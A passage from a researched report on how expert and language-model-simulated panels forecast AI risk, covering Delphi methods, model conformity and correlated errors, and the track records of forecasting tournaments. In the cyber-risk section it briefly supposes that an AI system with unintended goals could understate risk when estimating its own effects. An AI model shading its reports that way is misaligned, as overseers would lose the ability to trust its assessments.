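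Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange results and that people have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. He had not seen anyone try them on AI risk. A range is also hard to prove wrong, so experts would struggle to learn from their mistakes. But his simplest proposal, to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, would take very little effort to try.

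### Devil's advocates and minority reports

If no one on a panel disagrees, the organisers can ask somebody to argue the other side. Turoff advised including a couple of devil's advocates "on general principle" but gave no evidence that it helps.

Most of the evidence comes from groups that met in person and discussed subjects other than AI. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues compared ways of running strategy discussions among business students. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the result. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that people playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really held the minority view. Listeners may discount an argument when they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

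For an AI panel, this favours recruiting real dissenters, whether the majority is calm or alarmed. An anonymous Delphi could hide that a comment came from an assigned advocate, which might make panellists take it more seriously. Hiding this would also mislead them about what their colleagues think, so the organisers should at least say that some comments are assigned and keep the advocate's estimates out of the results.

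In a minority report, dissenters publish their own account alongside the majority's. This keeps their reasons intact, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same document. The United States then invaded, and inspectors later found that the programme had not been revived. One case can't show how often minority reports are ignored, and nobody seems to have tested whether they change how officials respond to forecasts about AI.

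### What it costs to keep dissent

Arguments need much more space than ratings. According to Turoff, the second questionnaire in a policy Delphi is usually five to ten times as long as the first. Vicente Oliva notes that long questionnaires can lower the response rate, so a study designed to protect minority views may discourage the people who hold them from responding. In a 1968 exercise on American national priorities, the staff kept the distinguished panel's comments in full, and Turoff found the result painful to read. The European researchers published only selected quotations because they had too many comments to reproduce.

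Shortening the comments gives the facilitator back the power to decide which arguments to keep. But giving every view equal space can make one dissenter look as important as the 19 people who disagree with her. Stating how many experts support each scenario reduces this problem.

A map of disagreement may also have less influence than a single figure. An official who receives two scenarios can choose the more convenient one and truthfully say that experts support it. Vicente Oliva warns that decision-makers may resist findings that challenge conventional thinking, though her review doesn't measure how often this happens. Organisers can make the map easier to use by listing the options that every camp rates as desirable and feasible. For example, if the sceptics and the worried experts both want companies to report serious AI incidents, a government can require this without deciding who is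 right about catastrophe.

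## Expert panels simulated by language models

Writing out all of a panel's arguments takes up a lot of its members' time. A language model can fill in a long questionnaire in minutes, so researchers have begun to replace some or all of the experts with simulated ones. However, simulated experts may agree only because one model wrote all their answers.

### How a simulated panel works

Organisers start by writing short profiles of imaginary experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used five for questions about cyberattacks, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The researchers gave a language model one profile at a time, along with the question and the evidence, and asked for an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another copy of the model acted as facilitator and summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher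 and lower figures, without names. Each simulated expert then received the summary and revised its estimate. The researchers then combined the answers, using the mean for most single figures and the median for skewed ones.

A three-round Delphi with human experts typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to repeat a human study of ransomware in about 11 minutes. The simulation cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Organisers can also rerun a simulated panel with new evidence or a reworded question, and the simulated experts won't be anchored on their earlier answers.

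### Accuracy on questions with known answers

The true chance that a new type of attack will succeed is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz set two tests that any reliable estimator should pass. It should be accurate on similar questions with known answers and become less accurate when relevant evidence is removed.

They used three published benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

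| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels also passed the second test. On Cybench, the correlation between estimated and true success rates was 0.97 with full information and −0.22 when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. The estimates were not simply memorized Cybench scores, because the models were wrong by 13 to 19 points on average when the researchers asked for the scores without providing any other results.

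These are good results, but the questions were much easier than forecasting transformative AI. The panels mostly filled gaps in a list of known numbers, and their largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent on the list. Forecasts of transformative AI always go beyond known cases. The simulated experts also answered these questions only once, so the results are not evidence that Delphi feedback helps. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

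### Human and simulated experts on the same attack

The ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated had included its own simulated panel. That study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the four-factor risk model described earlier to nine types of attack. For each type, an expert might have to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or 50 figures per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol and covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses.

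The simulated panel had five profiles, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It answered once, because a second round had made little difference to quality in early trials. The estimates of AI's effect in the other eight scenarios came only from this panel, though a human expert checked them for implausible values.

The simulated panel's estimates of the probability that each step of an attack succeeds were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. For example, halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success would cut the total risk to an eighth. The human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

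The simulated panel also gave too little weight to extreme losses by the human panel's standards. As the assumed AI became more capable, the human experts' distributions developed longer tails of very large losses, while the simulated experts' showed no such pattern. Narrow ranges can make a danger look smaller even when the most likely value rises. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this mean:

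mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose a successful attack without AI causes between $1 million and $21 million in damage, most likely $2 million, with a mean of $5 million. A simulated expert then raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million because of AI, but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million. The mean drops to $2.5 million, so AI appears to halve the average damage. Murray and colleagues think this kind of effect helps explain why two of their scenarios, including espionage by the most capable attackers, had lower estimated risk with current AI than without it.

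Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The results also don't show that language models are cautious in general, because Lorenz and Fritz got very different figures when they repeated the study with different models. The table gives the medians for the most capable AI in the study.

| Panel | Number of attackers | Attempts per attacker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 |
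| Human experts | 30 | 400 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 30% fewer attacks with GPT-5.1's estimates than with the human experts', and 13 times as many with Opus 4.1's. The models' written reasons don't explain the difference, since both mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement.

Human panels can disagree with each other too. In an earlier study of malware led by Malcolm Murray, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human panel's 120 millimetres. In all three comparisons, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human ones near known baselines and diverged as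 the questions became more speculative.

### How a correct minority answer disappeared

One ransomware question shows how feedback can remove a correct minority answer from a simulated panel. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated how AI would change the amount paid by victims who pay, so they started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000 (30% of $550,000), and the fifth started from $550,000.

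In the Opus panel, this expert first estimated $575,000. The feedback gave a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The expert then dropped to $275,000, 93% of the way to the mean, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." Nobody had offered a reason to think the first estimate was wrong. The other experts' written reasons did not mention the 30% calculation, which appeared only in the models' reasoning traces (the working they produce before an answer), so the feedback couldn't show that the panel was answering two different questions.

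The corresponding expert in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every expert in both panels started within 6% of $550,000. They found the problem because they had kept the first answers and the reasoning behind them. It would not have been visible from the final median of either panel.

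### Twelve simulated panels on generative AI

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) applied the method to the future of generative AI. Every participant was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a randomly chosen nationality, education and professional background. Panels of 5 or 15 members answered 5 or 15 questions, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

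Over five rounds, the simulated experts answered open questions and rated statements from 1 to 5. This process generated ideas rather than revising estimates. The facilitator, also GPT-4o-mini, used only the average ratings to write questions for the next round, so it could not detect when the experts disagreed about a statement.

Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic inequality in 11, and regulation and technical innovation in ten each. These counts are approximate, because the study's table lists two runs as not mentioning regulation, while its text describes ideas about regulation from both. The futures described include a "tech cold war" between countries with separate AI systems, and "AI refugees" who move to places with better funding and technology. The researchers did not combine the drivers into full scenarios or ask for probabilities.

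The researchers checked the results only by repeating the runs, not by comparing them with a human panel or with later events. The repeated runs produced similar topics, which shows that the model's answers are fairly stable, but a bias in its training would also recur across runs.

None of the 120 simulated experts in the 12 runs raised existential risk. In the open-ended survey mentioned earlier, 3% of AI researchers named it as their main concern. If each simulated expert had independently had a 3% chance of raising it, the chance that none would do so was only 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their constructively worded questions may have contributed to the positive tone. Even so, a list of the drivers of AI outcomes drawn only from these runs would have omitted one of the main subjects of dispute.

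### How many experts a simulated panel is worth

Giving one model several profiles does little to create independent opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialists with five generic superforecasters in the malware study, the panel's estimates changed by only 3.0 percentage points on average with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. In the ransomware study, feedback reduced the difference between estimates from different profiles on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but it reduced the difference between models given the same profile only from 4.8 points to 4.4.

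Lorenz and Fritz compare this with a finding by James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) that simulated survey respondents' answers matched those of real people on average but varied too little. They recommend judging uncertainty by first-round answers and differences between models rather than by the final spread.

A standard formula shows what correlated errors cost. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth about as much as that of this many independent forecasters:

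*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.5. A simulated market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, though the difference is within the margin of error.

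Mixing models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar methods of training from human feedback as possible causes. Some questions may also have been in the training data.

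These correlations probably overstate how much the models depend on one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than chance predicts because some questions are harder than others. Two human forecasters who each give a 10% chance to an event that then happens are both off by 90 percentage points, even if they have never read the same article. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no forecasts, which have only one wrong answer. A fairer test would compare the models' correlations with those of human experts on the same questions.

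### Conformity between models

The 2025 study of generative AI treats the bandwagon effect as negligible in simulated panels, because no participant has a stronger personality than another. Experiments on groups of models contradict this. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model answered questions alongside six simulated colleagues. Llama3-70B conformed to a wrong majority 69.9% of the time when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. A lone dissenter doesn't always reduce conformity. When one of the six disagreed with the rest, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9%.

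Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely in how often they conform. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that conformed to the majority ranged from 8% to 90% across four models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that larger and more accurate models tended to conform less, and that harder tasks increased conformity. But size does not reliably predict conformity, since in *Silent Dissent* a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters conformed more often (39%) than one with 4 billion (8%).

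Organisers could instruct the models to resist pressure, but a model that never changes its answer can't learn from a good argument. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong and how often it corrects a mistake when they are right. It concludes that methods for reducing conformity improve one of these but worsen the other.

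Telling simulated experts to argue doesn't guarantee that their disagreements will appear in the results. In the German energy study *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a single model played five experts, with instructions to be critical and not to converge too quickly. But the panel had to record one consensus answer for every item, so any remaining disagreement appeared only in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

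### Helping experts instead of replacing them

A model can help a panel without supplying any of its estimates. The ransom question suggests that organisers could run a cheap simulated panel before the real one to find questions that the simulated experts interpret in different ways. They could then fix the wording before taking up the real experts' time.

Models can also summarise experts' written reasons, as in the 272-expert study. Like a human facilitator, a model may leave out an argument that only one person made, so organisers should ask it to link each point to the original comments.

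A third use is to search for missing arguments. After the experts have given their first estimates, a model could read their comments and list routes to disaster, or reasons for calm, that nobody had mentioned. The experts would then decide which to consider. A bad suggestion would take up a few minutes of their time, whereas a bad estimate from a simulated expert would go straight into the result. The organisers should label the model's suggestions, as they would a devil's advocate's comments. In the 2025 simulated Delphi, 12 runs failed to mention existential risk, so a model's list can't be the only one.

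Some evidence suggests that this general kind of help works. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025 that language model assistants made human forecasters more accurate, at least on questions whose answers the researchers could check.

### When models forecast the effects of AI

AI changes quickly, and a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training data. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, about 15 months before the simulated Delphi on generative AI. Organisers can add recent evidence to the briefing. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 newer observations of the ice sheets, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. But whoever chooses which recent AI developments to include can influence the whole panel at once.

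Training data may also contain the forecasts that a simulated panel is supposed to check. Simulated experts who answer 5% may only be repeating the median from the AI Impacts survey, as human panellists who know that figure may do. Developers also train models in how to discuss AI and its dangers, so a calm or worried answer may partly reflect a company's choices. Five profiles on the same model would all share that influence.

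In the cyber-risk study, the model was also partly estimating its own effects. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to set the current level of AI capability, then had the same model estimate how much AI at that level would help criminals. This does not show that the estimates were wrong, but an AI system's answer is poor evidence on whether AI systems might pursue goals their developers did not intend, because a system with such goals could have a reason to understate the risk.

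## How accurate expert groups have been about AI

The most direct way to judge a panel of people or language models is to check how its past forecasts turned out. Researchers can now do this for some forecasts about AI, nearly all of which covered only a few years.

### What a score measures

The Brier score, which gives tournament participants a reason to report what they believe, also measures their accuracy afterwards. For *N* yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared error:

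*B* = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)² / *N*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters consider the same ten events, and one of the ten happens.

| Forecaster | Probability given to each event | Penalty for the event that happened | Penalty for each of the others | Brier score |
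|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| Tom | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Lena | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |

Priya gave a 10% chance to the event that happened, but she still has the best score because one in ten of her events occurred. Anyone who looked only at that event would choose Tom, who said 50% every time.

Giving a low probability to something that then happens does not prove poor forecasting. If a forecaster correctly gives 2.3% to each of 30 unrelated events, there is about an even chance that at least one will happen. Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence of a mistake.

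### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. These questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

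| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given the olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should have moved to 79% in favour of the experts' forecast on this result alone. That is a substantial change, although the experts had also thought the result unlikely.

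The same advances in language models probably raised all the scores, so the four results should not be treated as independent. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they depended entirely on one cause, the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even on that generous assumption, both groups seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

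Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The superforecasters thus expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about these climate technologies. Opposite errors like these may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This overall similarity doesn't mean that the two groups are equally reliable on AI.

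Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile of a normal distribution. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose a great deal, so its good overall result must have come from other questions.

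The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating trends. Taking the median can therefore improve accuracy on ordinary questions, even though it hides dissenting views when a panel is divided.

### Does short-run accuracy predict views on catastrophe?

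The institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result weakens an argument for the lower estimates. People in the tournament who were better at predicting one another's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, which would support those estimates if such people were also better at predicting events. So far, people who predicted events well have not tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe.

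However, the result doesn't show that forecasting skill and risk estimates are unrelated. The test had only 38 questions, many with easy answers, so luck could have hidden a modest link. The most and least worried participants also made similar short-run forecasts, so their accuracy could not have differed much.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been less wrong, but if he doesn't, the two groups will be almost equally accurate, since both thought it very likely that he wouldn't.

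### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 because a tournament held once can't show how people respond to new evidence. *Introducing LEAP*, published by the institute, describes the panel as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Panellists receive new questions about AI every month, and the institute repeats some of them later.

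LEAP's second round ran in August and September 2025 with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *Wave 2* (2025) lists the experts as 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists (23%), 60 economists and 57 people from industry. This group is much broader than the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveys, so it includes more people who study how technology spreads, and its forecasts of test scores depend less on people who build AI systems.

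Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all questions, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement among experts.

In a hypothetical case, one expert expects a milestone in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each forecast is 5² = 25. The variance between the experts is also 25, because each date is five years from their average of 2040. The total variance is therefore 50, a standard deviation of about seven years. A report that gave only the experts' best guesses would omit the variance within each forecast, which is half the total.

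Some LEAP questions about the distant future are hard to score because people may disagree about what happened. The institute sometimes deals with this by asking what the panel itself will say later. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the answer to such a question is not a probability of AI progress, although the institute first reported it as one.

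Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress by 2030. She expects 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 15% to call it rapid even if it isn't. She should then predict that 10% × 80% + 90% × 15% = 21.5% of the panel will call progress rapid, which is more than twice her own probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its description and maintained that the main findings stood. titotal thought that many respondents had probably misread the long question anyway, in which case nobody knows exactly what their answers mean. titotal proposed asking a plain question about progress alongside separate questions that can be scored, which would fix this with little downside.

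### How the panel changed its mind

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked panellists how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

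In the second survey, the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Transformative AI is comparable to agriculture rather than electricity, so the closest figure to a probability of transformative AI by 2040 is the sum for levels 9 and 10, which was 35% for the experts and 31.5% for superforecasters.

Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved in nine months. The superforecasters may have moved further because they were learning from progress they had underestimated. But panellists could also read the published results of the first survey, so some superforecasters may simply have moved towards the experts. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a level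 and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it was that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. It defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median answer of 80%.

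The institute then asked when this would happen if it happened before 2100. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Those dates assume that the panel agrees at some point this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough, because the medians may come from different people. An expert who thinks her colleagues will be slow to recognise AGI should also give a later date than the date she expects AGI itself.

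### A forecast that reality nearly overtook within weeks

Panellists answered this survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They also forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the record on METR's tests was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
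| Year with a 50% chance of eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

If the 1.5 hours had doubled every seven months, roughly METR's long-run rate for tasks completed half the time, the record would have been about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. That matches the experts' median, though they may not have calculated it this way. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. If the record goes well past 3.5 hours, the typical panellist will have underestimated how far the trend had accelerated.

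The superforecasters had predicted later dates than the experts for every AI result in the earlier table, but they now expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Which group was more cautious in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to which will be more cautious in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published an overall accuracy score for LEAP. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged from recent test scores that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Individual results like these are informative, but they don't show how accurate the panel has been on questions where nothing dramatic happened.

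### Forecasting platforms

Forecasts on forecasting platforms have also been wrong in both directions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress on Metaculus, covering periods from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. Their economic forecasts were also slightly high, though this could have been chance.

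Many of these questions asked for a quantity, so Prieto used a logarithmic score instead of a Brier score. This score is positive when a forecaster does better than someone who spreads probability evenly over every allowed answer. About 70% of the forecasts had a positive score when their questions closed. Prieto reports an average score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. AI may be harder to forecast than the site's other subjects, but the gap may also come partly from how organisers set up the questions. A very wide range of allowed answers makes it easier to score well, because forecasters earn points by ruling out absurd ones.

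Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to test calibration, so good comparisons of platforms and panels on the same AI questions are rare. Metaculus forecasters and participants in the 2022 tournament both underestimated progress on AI tests, but they answered different questions, so their results don't show which group was more accurate.

There is much more evidence on the accuracy of forecasting platforms when all subjects are included. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

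A difference in scores can also mislead if two groups answered different questions, because one group's questions may have been easier. Someone forecasting fair coin tosses can average no better than 0.25 on the Brier score, while someone who gives 1% to events that happen 1% of the time will average 0.0099.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that compares AI systems with people at forecasting. Its superforecasters answered once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the organisers adjust the Brier scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the superforecasters' complaint that each adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the outcome, but the complaint is reasonable.

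AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in Metaculus's seasonal cup in September 2026, competing with people to forecast the same events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had already found AI systems as accurate as superforecasters. These results are better than those of simulated panels on speculative questions about cyberattacks and ice sheets, but the cup tested only short-term forecasts, since all its questions resolved by September.

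### Trend models and company leaders

Researchers can also forecast transformative AI by extending trends in computing power. A model by the research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need, using scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. With its standard inputs, the model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

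The model's 70% is well above the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 that the LEAP experts' answers imply. Part of the gap arises because the two figures are for different milestones. It will not be clear which method is better until one of the milestones is reached or missed.

The AI Futures Project's trend model centers on an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group uses METR's task lengths to estimate how much progress this would require. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence after the group improved its model and evidence. More confidence is not evidence of accuracy, and none of the panels here has forecast the same milestone.

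Company leaders have usually been the most optimistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He said his own forecasts from March 2025 had also underestimated it.

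Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, readers should have expected it to take 6 to 18 months. The upper end is only a year late, but it is three times the predicted wait. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, superintelligence that a leader expects in four years could take 12. Todd's comparison is informal, and the result depends on which of the leaders' many statements count as forecasts.

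Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Over these 18 months, at least, the gap came more from panellists expecting too little than from leaders expecting too much. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Todd co-founded, compared AGI dates from five kinds of experts and judged none of them especially reliable.

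### From test scores to catastrophe

Forecasters who have accurately predicted AI test results have shown that they can judge how quickly developers will improve their systems. To forecast a catastrophe, they must also judge whether those systems will pursue harmful goals, whether companies will notice, and how governments and the public will respond.

Skill at forecasting AI's technical progress may not extend to forecasting politics, geopolitics and culture. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write out their reasoning, followed by agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. Nardo thinks these areas will increasingly decide how AI turns out. One essay by an unusually successful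 forecaster can't establish a rule, but many routes to catastrophe depend on the areas where it failed.

Accuracy also declines as forecasts extend further into the future. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Both periods are far shorter than the time until 2100, which is more than 26,000 days away.

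Forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot yet be checked against outcomes. In LEAP's ninth survey, experts put the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this threshold in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and reports the estimates in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 272-expert Delphi study's averages were far higher, but the two results do not contradict each other because $100 billion in losses was enough to meet that study's threshold.

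Several years without this catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the 0.3% forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives the catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 90%, so the outcome was only 1.11 times as likely on the first forecast. A reader who had considered the two equally credible should then favour the lower forecast by just 53% to 47%. Even if the forecasts were 2% and 20% for 2050, reaching that year without the catastrophe would move the reader only to 55%.

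Questions about events short of catastrophe can show sooner which forecasters are more accurate. The same LEAP survey included questions about smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, the decline of democracy in large economies, and government restrictions on releasing AI models. These topics are more closely related to how AI might cause a catastrophe than a mathematics test is, and panellists who disagree about catastrophe may also disagree about them. Their answers could show who best understands crime or government, but someone could be right about both and still misjudge whether an AI system would turn against its operators.

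In September 2026, the institute also launched a dashboard on which several language models continuously forecast catastrophic risks. The institute argues that the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters, but their accuracy, like that of human forecasters, has been measured only on questions with known answers. The dashboard can show how the models' estimates change after an incident or a new law, but not whether they are correct.
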